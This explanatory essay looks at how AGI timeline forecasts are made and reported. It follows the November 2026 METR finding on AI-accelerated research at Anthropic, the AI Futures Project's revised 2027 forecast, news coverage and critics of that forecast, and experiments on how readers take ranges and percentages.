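Todd's rule also leaves more uncertainty than it seems to. In January 2025 Amodei expected AI to be better than people at almost everything in two or three years. Under the rule, this would take one to three times as long as he expected, so it would happen between January 2027 and January 2034. Todd derived the rule from much shorter forecasts, and nobody knows whether it works over several years.

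## The return of 2027 in November 2026

In August the AI Futures Project called its timelines "slightly shorter" in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. Less than three months later it shortened them much more, mainly because of a report about one company.

### What METR measured at Anthropic

That report was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. METR, which measures time horizons, wanted to know whether AI was speeding up the work of the people who build it. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for 11 weeks. METR interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and AI use. It took no payment apart from free use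 of Anthropic's models for the work.

The main public measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of an index by the research group Epoch AI that combines scores from many tests into one number. Anthropic's models gained about 15 points a year before October 2025 and about 29 points a year after it, which is 1.9 times as fast. METR gave several other figures, and they mean different things:

| Figure | Meaning |
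|---|---|
| 1.9 times | Growth in scores since October 2025, compared with the earlier rate |
| 1.5 to 2.8 times | 95% confidence interval for that estimate |
| 1.1 to 2.9 times | Results of analysing the same scores in other ways |
| 1.4 times | Result when other developers' models are included |
| 1.3 to 3 times | Values that would not surprise METR, around its overall estimate of "about twice" |

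Even a writer who followed the subject closely mixed two of them up. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, labelled the last range a confidence interval, although it was METR's judgement and not a statistical result. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI that builds better AI.)

The estimate also depends on models that outsiders can't test. As Mowshowitz pointed out, someone looking only at Anthropic's released models could still argue that progress jumped once, with the Mythos model, without a lasting change of pace. The unreleased models make that argument hard to defend. All the figures are for well-specified tasks with checkable answers, and METR was unsure how far they apply to messier work.

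METR then guessed that AI had caused most of the current acceleration, "perhaps" about 80%. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thought other factors had probably contributed in late 2025, when the acceleration began. One researcher told METR that coding an idea and getting the experiment running used to take a day or two, so AI's help made it worth trying more ideas. Another sometimes handed ten ideas to AI agents at once. On its own, AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, though researchers saw "signs of life".

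Readers can check much less of this than they can of the test scores. Anthropic had the right to remove any information that was not public, and it redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying the details could help other developers speed up. The public version includes the curve behind the 1.9, but few of the reasons for the 80%. METR published a table of what it had seen and could not discuss, and acknowledged that it might lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions.

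Anthropic's formal threshold for this kind of acceleration is met when progress is roughly twice as fast as before and the increase is plausibly due to AI. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considered it plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had already crossed this threshold. On 10 November Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models, not what it had observed in current ones. The AI Futures Project published its new forecast the same day.

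### From a doubled pace to a date

Lifland and colleagues first separated AI's share of the speedup from the rest. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before, the extra speed is 0.9, and AI's 80% share of that is 0.72. AI alone would therefore make progress about 1.7 times as fast. This result is uncertain because both inputs are. The same calculation gives about 1.2 with METR's low figure of 1.3, and 2.6 with its high figure of 3.

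They then compared this 1.7-fold speedup with *AI 2027*. In a model run that roughly reproduces the scenario, AI doesn't speed up progress by that much until about April 2027, so reality appeared to be five months ahead. The scenario's own speedups, such as fourfold by March 2027, are for research on algorithms alone. The speedup in overall progress is smaller and comes later, because overall progress also depends on computing power, and a new algorithm improves a model's abilities only after the company has used it in a training run.

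A 1.7-fold speedup of progress also requires researchers to work much more than 1.7 times as fast. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains why, using the simpler case in which AI doubles the pace. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the investigation. Better algorithms are only one source of progress, so they would have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast. Researchers also need computing power for experiments. If labour and computing power matter equally, labour must speed up by the square of that factor, or four to nine times. Discoveries also get harder as the easy ones run out, so she estimated, with great uncertainty, that labour must speed up about ten times. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff reported that AI made them about 12 times as fast.

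The forecasters had not expected anything like this. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of their model had given less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by 1.7 times or more in November. So they tried several ways of estimating when a Superhuman AI Researcher would arrive, most of them simple:

| Method | Date for a Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Existing model, keeping only runs that match the 1.7 | February 2027 (median) |
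| Extending the growth of AI's "research taste" in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the growth in the speedup that each extra point on the index brings | July or December 2027 |
| Extending Anthropic's figures on how much of its research is automated | Late 2027 |
| A simple model by the researcher Tom Davidson | Some time in 2027, if software improvements alone can sustain an explosion |
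| Extending the speedup that staff report | Mid-2028 |

The second row has two dates because the calculation gives July or September depending on whether it allows for uncertainty in the inputs. This distinction also caused trouble in January.

The earliest date in the table deserves the most suspicion. To get it, Lifland and colleagues ran their August model many times with different inputs and kept only the runs that matched the 1.7 speedup. In Kokotajlo's version, very few runs had reached that speed. The remaining runs are a good guide if the model is right and only its inputs were off. But if the model is wrong, those runs may have reached 1.7 for the wrong reasons and would not be reliable evidence about 2027. Lifland and colleagues looked for the cause of the model's failure and came to no strong conclusion. They also found that the dates moved later when they kept only runs in which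 AI's speedup had been 1.2 in May.

The methods agree fairly well, but they are not independent, since several rely on data from Anthropic and two rely on self-reports from its staff. Self-reported speed is the input most open to exaggeration, yet extrapolating from it gives the latest of the forecast dates.

The update reported that all its authors had concluded a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027. They gave Top-Expert-Dominating AI, their working definition of AGI, a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development by much. They published quickly because they considered the matter urgent, and warned of possible modelling errors, which they thought very unlikely to change the main conclusions.

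### A title more certain than the forecast

The update is titled "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". "Looks like" is a weak hedge that a hurried writer could easily drop.

Whether the rest of the title fits the forecast depends on what counts as the explosion. If it begins when AI can do AI research without people, "will happen in 2027" is a strong way of saying "will probably begin in 2027". If it includes the jump to AI that beats top experts at nearly everything, the title goes further than some of the paper's authors did. A forecaster who gives that jump a 35% chance of happening before 2028 thinks it almost twice as likely not to happen by then.

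The title also leaves out the condition that nobody slows development. When the odds are close to even, a modest chance of the industry-wide pause the authors were calling for could bring the overall probability below 50%.

"After all" suggests a return to an earlier belief, but the authors' recorded medians were already later than 2027 when *AI 2027* appeared. The November update expresses more confidence in that year than *AI 2027* did. In August, Kokotajlo had given a Superhuman AI Researcher a 50% chance of arriving before 2029, so his forecast had changed by at least a year. Lifland's changed more, from a spring median of around mid-2033 for Top-Expert-Dominating AI to at least a 35% chance of its arriving within 14 months.

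### Who reported the reversal

METR's finding reached general readers at once, on 5 November, when local television sites in the United States carried an Associated Press story, Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026). Its summary line said Anthropic was developing its AI systems "around twice as quickly" as a year earlier. That is a fair short version, but METR had measured how fast test scores rose, and a company can improve its scores faster without producing new systems any sooner. The summary line also gave no range.

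Smaller outlets were more careful. Radar Digital's *Anthropic* (2026) put both main caveats in its headline, which said that the models advanced 1.9 times faster "in tests" and that the company had restricted the evidence. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), a two-minute newsletter item, included the range of 1.1 to 2.9, the lower figure for all developers, the tentative 80% and the redactions. Bot Mutiny listed what METR had not shown, including that AI was improving itself without human involvement. None of these stories gave a date for AGI, and METR had not published one.

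The new date reached a large Chinese audience. On 12 November the news portal ifeng carried 新智元's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), whose headline means "Former OpenAI researcher changes his tune: superhuman AI researcher may come as early as next year". Of the news stories found, it gives the most complete account of the forecast. It said that "80%" was a guess, explained that a median of February 2027 means about an even chance by then, and warned that outsiders had to rely on METR's judgement for the 1.7. It also reported that Kokotajlo felt fear, sadness and anger about the result.

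Even so, the page's short description wrongly said that the forecast date for the superhuman researcher had moved five months earlier. As the story itself explained, five months was how far real progress was ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. Kokotajlo's forecast had moved by more than twice that. Many people see only that description, in search results or a shared link.

A week later, on 19 November, the American military news site Defense One published Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*. The rest of the headline was "Experts say superintelligent AI may arrive as soon as next year", and the line beneath it said that AI was speeding up research and might create "a runaway loop". Nextgov's *‘I was seriously wrong’* (2026) republished the story for readers who work in government technology. A headline has far less room than a full story, but for many readers it is the whole forecast:

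| Checklist question | Croxton's headline and summary line | 新智元's full story |
|---|---|---|
| Whose date? | "Experts" | The AI Futures Project, with Kokotajlo named |
| Which milestone? | Superintelligent AI | Superhuman AI Researcher, with a definition |
| Which statistic? | An early possibility ("as soon as") | "Likely" in 2027, plus medians from separate methods |
| What range? | None | February 2027 to mid-2028, across three methods |
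| On what condition? | None | No significant deliberate slowdown |
| What did they say before? | Somebody "was seriously wrong" | Kokotajlo gave even odds before 2029 |

"May" and "as soon as" make the Defense One headline accurate, since people who give superintelligence a 10% chance in 2027 could agree with it, and so could people who give it 60%. The word "experts" is more likely to mislead, because it suggests that experts in general have changed their minds. Six months earlier, the median member of the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel expected AGI in 2050, if it came this century at all.

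The quotation is the most striking part of the headline, but it conveys very little without the speaker's name, because several people could truthfully have said it that month. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt, for example, had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times during 2026, according to Mowshowitz. Admitting an error about the current pace of research concedes less than admitting one about the arrival of superintelligence, but the headline encourages readers to assume the second.

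The outlets that had reported the delay in January seem to have missed the reversal. A few news searches found no story about it in The Guardian, The Independent, Inc, the Daily Mirror or The Washington Post by early December, though such searches can miss articles. A reader who learned from one of these outlets that *AI 2027* had put superintelligence off until 2034 would probably still believe it. The big alarming story in the general press that week was Paul Christiano's warning in Toronto, which some papers credited to Geoffrey Hinton.

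### The case against 2027

The economics blogger Karthik Tadepalli first wrote an explainer that largely endorsed METR's findings, but he changed his mind within about two weeks. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, published on 22 November, Tadepalli (2026) argued that people were drawing conclusions from the report that its evidence could not support.

METR studied how much AI helps with AI research. The AI Futures Project's model assumes that more of the same research will take AI from being a superhuman researcher to beating experts in every field. People with long timelines usually dispute that assumption. They expect AI to need data from medicine, law or management that better programming cannot supply. METR found nothing inside Anthropic that bears on whether AI needs such data, so someone who held that view in October had no reason to drop it in November.

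This is a good argument against treating the report as evidence for superintelligence, but it doesn't challenge the forecast of a superhuman researcher. Tadepalli accepts that it also doesn't show the later step is slow. He finds a bottleneck in such fuzzy tasks plausible but says he hasn't thought about it nearly enough to join the debate. His disagreement with Lifland and colleagues may be narrower than the two titles suggest. He summarises them as predicting "superintelligence in 2027", but those at the low end of their range don't expect Top-Expert-Dominating AI by then either.

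Tom Davidson's simple model supplied one of the dates in the update. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) moved strongly towards an earlier date for the full automation of AI research, but only moderately towards an intelligence explosion afterwards. An explosion requires a loop in which better AI does more research, which produces better AI, even with a fixed supply of chips. He thought recent progress had shown the first part of the loop to be much stronger than he had believed, and had ruled out the view that a shortage of computing power would stop AI from speeding up research at all. But he thought the shortage could still limit that speed-up later, and he called an intelligence explosion "far from inevitable".

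Tadepalli's other objections are about the 1.7. METR had ruled out training compute as the main cause of the acceleration, but not the computing power that Anthropic uses for experiments. If that had grown at twice its usual rate, a model of Greenblatt's implies that overall progress would be 1.24 times as fast with no extra help from AI. Dividing METR's 1.9 by this would leave roughly 1.5 for everything else. Tadepalli thinks such growth is very likely, since a company whose researchers have become more productive has good reason to give them more chips. METR may have seen figures that settle the question, but readers can't tell because of the redactions.

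He also doubts that Anthropic's researchers have become several times faster. In his earlier explainer, he needed a sevenfold speedup of their labour to account for METR's result. By his calculation, a company with that speedup would rather lose 98% of its researchers than its AI, which treats one person working at seven times normal speed as worth 49 people at normal speed. He suspects that few at Anthropic would accept that trade. When OpenAI asked its researchers a similar question, the median researcher would have given up 40% of headcount to keep using the latest AI, which implies a speedup of only about 1.3 times.

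The comparison with OpenAI is weaker than it seems, because OpenAI's researchers compared the latest AI with GPT-5.2, an older model that was already useful, whereas the Anthropic figures are supposed to measure the whole benefit of AI. The 1.3 therefore underestimates the total, and Tadepalli himself expects the true figure to be higher. But his complaint about the polls is hard to dismiss. Anthropic's staff answered them with emoji reactions in a chat program, and he suspects that people who readily say they are "12 times" as fast would hesitate to say they were 1,100% more productive.

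Mowshowitz objected more to the timing of the new forecasts than to their direction. He put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at under 50%, "but not so far under", and would be surprised if, without a slowdown, nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He worried that some people now treated superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome rather than one possibility. But he thought many of them should have changed their minds months earlier, because the companies had been describing the acceleration all along. Six weeks before METR's report, Anthropic's documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 had given an estimated speedup of at least 1.5 times.

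Mowshowitz's "under 50%" and the AI Futures Project's "likely" could be as close as 45% and 55%, though in a headline they would look like opposite views. Mowshowitz also advised preparing for the crucial events to come either in 2027 or later, and he rejected any plan that would fail in either case.

Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, disagreed by much more. He gave full automation roughly a 20% chance of happening before 2029, and his median was 2040.

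These objections circulated mostly on blogs, and some came too late for the main stories. The Associated Press reported METR's finding before any of the objections appeared. 新智元 published on the same day as Davidson and ten days before Tadepalli, and Defense One published its story three days before Tadepalli's post.

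## What readers take from a date and its uncertainty

Printing a forecaster's uncertainty along with the date takes up space, and many scientists and journalists worry that it reduces readers' trust. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) tested whether it does in five experiments with 5,780 people.

### Does a range cost trust?

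In the first experiment, 1,122 people read a short text about British unemployment, tigers in India or global warming. One group saw only a number, such as 1,484,000 unemployed. A second group also saw a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000. A third saw the number with a sentence saying there was "some uncertainty" and that it "could be somewhat higher or lower". On a seven-point scale, average trust in the number was 4.52 for the number alone, 4.31 with the range and 3.51 with the sentence. The small drop for the range could have been due to chance.

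Van der Bles and colleagues ran three more experiments of this kind and pooled the results. The table gives the effects in standard deviations, where 0.2 usually counts as small and 0.5 as medium:

| Compared with giving no uncertainty | Number with a range | Number with a sentence |
|---|---|---|
| How uncertain the number seemed | 0.43 higher | 0.88 higher |
| Trust in the number | 0.15 lower | 0.55 lower |
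| Trust in the source | 0.03 lower (could be chance) | 0.21 lower |

The comparison is a little unfair to the verbal version, because readers could see from the range that the unemployment figure was accurate to within about 5%, while "somewhat" could mean almost anything. People may have been right to trust the vaguer version less. But a reporter who replaces a forecaster's range with "though she admits she could be wrong" is also replacing a precise statement with a vague one, and probably loses some of readers' trust by doing so.

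The third experiment is the most useful for writing about AGI because it used a news-style text and tested seven ways of expressing uncertainty. Official figures showed that unemployment had fallen by 116,000, with a range of 17,000 to 215,000. Readers who saw the number and the range trusted the number about as much as readers who saw the number alone. Trust was about a third of a standard deviation lower among readers who saw only the range. Adding just the word "estimated" didn't lower trust, but readers didn't notice any extra uncertainty either. Geoffrey Hinton's "five to 20 years" is a range without a central estimate, so it may be less convincing than a median with a range around it.

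The last of the five experiments ran on the live BBC News website in October 2019. Readers of a story about unemployment saw one of three versions, and 1,531 of them answered questions about it. The rate had risen from 3.8% to 3.9%, and one version added a range for the new figure, "between 3.7% and 4.1%". People who saw the range thought the figure slightly less certain, but they trusted it and the statisticians behind it as much as other readers did. The range also gave them a reason to doubt that unemployment had risen at all, because it included the old figure of 3.8%.

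The numbers in these experiments all described the present, and people may react differently to a forecast. Readers probably expect some doubt about the future, so a range might reduce their trust even less. But a range from next year to 2050 could make them think the forecaster knows nothing. The experiments can't settle this, but they make fear of losing readers' trust a weak reason to leave out a range.

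The experiments by van der Bles and colleagues don't show that readers make good use of a range. In the second experiment, people thought the number was about equally uncertain when the range was halved or doubled in width. Without context, it's hard to know whether 71,000 either way is a lot. Years should be easier to judge, since most people can tell that "2027 to 2070" is less precise than "2027 to 2030".

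Van der Bles and colleagues note that a large body of research has found that people differ considerably in what they take "likely" and "unlikely" to mean. If two readers were told in November 2026 that a Superhuman AI Researcher was likely in 2027, one might have thought this meant a 55% chance and the other 90%. A reporter can avoid this ambiguity by printing the forecaster's percentage, if there is one.

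### What readers do with a percentage

Percentages cause confusion too, as Westwood, Messing and Lelkes (2020) found in *Projecting Confidence*, a study of election forecasts. They showed 4,151 Americans a projection for an invented Senate race. Some people saw a candidate's expected share of the vote, some saw her chance of winning, and some saw both. The two figures can differ widely even when they come from the same polls. In this race, 55% of the vote corresponded to an 87% chance of winning.

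People who saw "55% of the vote" expected the candidate to get 56.5%, on average. Those who saw "87% chance of winning" expected her to get 64.6%, which would be a landslide. Almost 9% of the people who saw only the chance of winning gave that number as her share of the vote.

Professional writers have made a similar mistake with AGI. *The Five-Year Mirage* reported a 25% chance from the combined Metaculus forecast as "one in four forecasters", and the Forecasting Research Institute's first report made the reverse mistake, reporting an expected share of panelists as a probability. A story about AGI that gives a percentage therefore needs to explain what it is a percentage of.

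Westwood and colleagues also asked people how likely the candidate was to win. Those who had just read that her chance was 87% put it at 70% on average. Answers moved towards 50% in all the groups, which may have been reasonable, because forecasters had been too confident about Hillary Clinton in 2016. If people treat AGI forecasts the same way, a reader who sees a 9% chance of AGI within a year may think the chance is higher.

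Some of the people who saw a vote share also saw a margin of error of two percentage points. The margin made no difference to their judgements or to how certain they felt. Along with the BBC result, this suggests that readers may notice a range but make little use of it. A reporter could state the uncertainty as a separate fact, such as "he sees a 6% chance that it still won't have happened in 2050". That seems harder to skip than a plus-or-minus sign, though neither study tested it.

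In a second experiment, 1,171 people played a voting game for money. Voting cost a dollar, and players gained two dollars if their team won and lost two if it didn't. When a forecast moved 20 points away from even odds, voting fell by 3.4%. Changes in the projected vote share had no detectable effect. So people may act on a probability even if they don't understand it well.

### Telling people 2026, 2030 or 2060

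The political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang tested whether an early date for advanced AI changes what people want governments to do. In their study of 2,440 American adults, three groups read that experts expected "transformative AI" to take people's jobs, with the year given as 2026, 2030 or 2060. A control group read no forecast. According to the abstract in UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025), people who read an earlier date were generally no more worried about losing jobs to AI, and no more likely to support a universal basic income, limits on automation or money for retraining. Reading any of the three dates made people more concerned about unemployment caused by technology, but it didn't change the policies they wanted.

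*People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), UC Merced's news story about the study, reports that only the group given the distant date, 2060, was significantly more worried about job loss. Menon and Zhang suggest that people may have found 2060 more believable than a forecast of imminent disruption.

The university's story is also a small example of how easily such findings get garbled. Its headline says people don't worry, although the groups who read a date, taken together, became more concerned. Its picture caption says a shorter timeline made workers slightly more worried, which contradicts the result for 2060 further down the page.

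The lack of an effect on policy may mean that people don't care much whether AI takes jobs in 2030 or 2060. Or they may not have believed the forecasts, in which case the experiment shows little about how they would react if they did. The second explanation has some support, because reading the forecasts barely changed people's own estimates of when automation would come.

*AI policy insights from the AIMS survey*, a post about a long-running American survey of attitudes to AI, argues that if people expect AGI within five years, policymakers should expect more public support for AI laws. Menon and Zhang's results are evidence against the idea that one alarming article would produce that support. They are weaker evidence about the effect of years of coverage, or about people who expect AGI soon for their own reasons.

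The experiment is also from March 2024, before AI agents were common at work. Every group that read a forecast saw a single year, so Menon and Zhang couldn't test whether people respond differently to a forecast such as "probably around 2030, but perhaps not until 2060".

### When does the public expect AGI?

Sentience Institute's *AIMS Survey 2024* reports that the American public expects general intelligence and superintelligence within two to five years. In a poll for the Future of Life Institute's *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI*, 49% of Americans expected "expert-level" AI within two years, and 49% expected superhuman AI within five. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI, described the first 49% as "the majority".

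Swedes were far more doubtful. For *When Will AI Transform Society?*, Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Kalucza (2025) wrote to a random sample of 4,046 adults between June and October 2024, and 1,026 replied. Only 28.4% thought AI would ever lead to computers or robots that could do all types of jobs as well as people, and the expected date was more than 20 years away. A larger share, 33.9%, expected superintelligent machines beyond human control. These answers can be consistent, since a machine could outwit everyone and still be bad at some manual jobs. But they suggest that many people didn't see the first development as a step towards the second.

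The difference between the countries may be largely due to the questions. Fors Connolly and colleagues first asked whether AI would ever reach their milestone, which included physical work, and requested a date only from people who said yes. An earlier American survey, described in GovAI's *High-level machine intelligence*, asked for the chance that such AI would exist in 10, 20 and 50 years, a format that suits uncertain people better.

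In spring 2026, YouGov (2026) asked 1,099 American citizens how AI compares with professionals at 22 activities, and how they thought it would compare a decade later. The table gives the share who thought AI was, or would be, better than the professionals:

| Activity | Now | In a decade |
|---|---|---|
| Creating software | 34% | 37% |
| Conducting scientific research | 26% | 28% |
| Diagnosing medical conditions | 22% | 31% |
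| Running a business | 12% | 14% |

These respondents don't seem to expect superintelligence by 2031. Of them, 44% thought AI would still be worse than people at running a business in 2036. When YouGov asked whether AI would eventually become more intelligent than people, 10% said it already was, 44% thought it likely, 27% thought it unlikely and 19% weren't sure. None of the published questions asked for a year.

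Some respondents probably don't have a date in mind until a pollster asks for one. They may also be thinking of different kinds of AI. For his Nieman Lab essay *“AI” discourse as misinformation*, Jonas Kaiser counted the terms in American news stories from November 2020 to November 2023 and found that journalists typically wrote just "AI", whether they meant chatbots or AGI. A person who has read years of such stories could easily answer a question about superhuman AI with ChatGPT in mind. Kaiser didn't count predictions, so his figures don't show how many stories gave a date for AGI or how many of those included a probability.

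It's hard to tell whether the public expects AI to advance faster or slower than experts do. The AIMS post found that the public's dates were earlier than those of expert surveys and prediction markets, but those used more specific definitions. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked about one measurable step, AI that can reliably do eight-hour software tasks, the public's median date was seven years later than the experts'. This suggests that the early dates people give for an event with a grand name don't reflect a firm belief about how fast AI will improve.

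Opinion about AI's broader effects doesn't seem to follow the forecasts closely either. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports two surveys of about 1,300 American adults, one in February and March and the other in June and July, with most of the same people taking part in both. Between the surveys, in April, the AI Futures Project brought its forecast dates forward by a year and a half. The share of people who expected AI to have a negative effect on the country over ten years went from 42% to 39%, a change small enough to be chance, while opposition to new data centres in people's own areas rose from 49% to 61%. Few of these people can have read about the April forecasts, so this is weak evidence about how forecasts affect opinion.

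### Does changing a date cost a forecaster credibility?

Election forecasters had a similar problem in 2016. Most of them gave Clinton a high chance of winning, and when she lost, many people said they had been wrong. Westwood and colleagues think this was partly because people hear "85%" as "she will win", although a candidate with an 85% chance loses about one time in seven.

The forecasters kept some of their influence. On the night of the 2018 congressional elections, the website FiveThirtyEight misread partial results, and its live forecast briefly gave the Republicans a 60% chance of keeping the House of Representatives. Betting odds on a Republican win then rose above 50%, and US government bond yields also rose briefly. Traders were evidently still watching a forecaster that many people thought had failed two years earlier. But they may have been more forgiving than newspaper readers,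 because a trader can profit from any source that is right slightly more often than the market.

Justin Grimmer, Dean Knox and Sean Westwood argue that presidential elections are too rare for anyone to judge from the results how good the forecasters are. Their paper is the subject of the blog post *Why are we making probabilistic election forecasts?* (2024). AGI forecasters are even harder to judge by results, because AGI can arrive for the first time only once. Until it does, readers who don't follow a forecaster's shorter-term predictions have little to judge her by except how often she changes her date.

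How bad a revised date looks probably depends on what readers were first told. Anne Marthe van der Bles warned in the Nuffield Foundation's *Uncertainty about facts can be reported without damaging public trust in news* that people may react badly if they "end up feeling misled" by uncertain estimates reported as absolutes. This was her expectation, not an experimental result, but it fits the reaction to *AI 2027*. Sriram Krishnan, the White House adviser, complained of "a bill of goods" when Kokotajlo said "around 2030". Someone who had read in April 2025 that Kokotajlo's median was 2028 and Eli Lifland's was 2031 would have had much less reason to be angry, because 2030 lies between those dates.

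Forecasters have a selfish reason to insist that news reports give the range along with the date. Without the range, an honest revision looks like a failure, so a forecaster who wants to protect her reputation is better off not revising her forecast.

### A January story in about 60 words

Lack of space is the obvious excuse for the omissions in January 2026. The Irish Examiner ran The Guardian's story under the headline "AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity". The following version uses only figures that were public at the time:

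> **Forecaster moves even-odds date for AGI from 2028 to 2030**
>
> Daniel Kokotajlo, co-author of *AI 2027*, now gives a 50% chance that AI will outperform top experts at nearly all mental tasks by the end of 2030. Last April his date was 2028. He sees a 9% chance that it happens this year and a 6% chance that it still hasn't happened in 2050.

In 64 words, the headline and paragraph name the forecaster and the milestone, compare two medians from the same person, and link each percentage to an event. They also give both ends of the range along with the median, as in the version that readers trusted in the study by van der Bles and colleagues.

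This story is duller than the original, and "even-odds date" is an ugly phrase. "AGI by 2030 now a coin toss, says forecaster" would be livelier, but it leaves out the old date, which is the news. Neither headline mentions doom, and an editor might object that this removes the reason most people would click. The scenario's deadly ending does belong in the story, but it could come in the second paragraph, where the reporter can explain that the scenario has another ending and that the new dates don't make either one more likely.

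The 64-word opening also doesn't explain why the date moved. One more sentence would do so and bring the opening to 85 words: "He and his colleagues say that improvements to their forecasting model changed their views more than new evidence about AI did." A reporter would have needed more time to find the figures than to fit them in.
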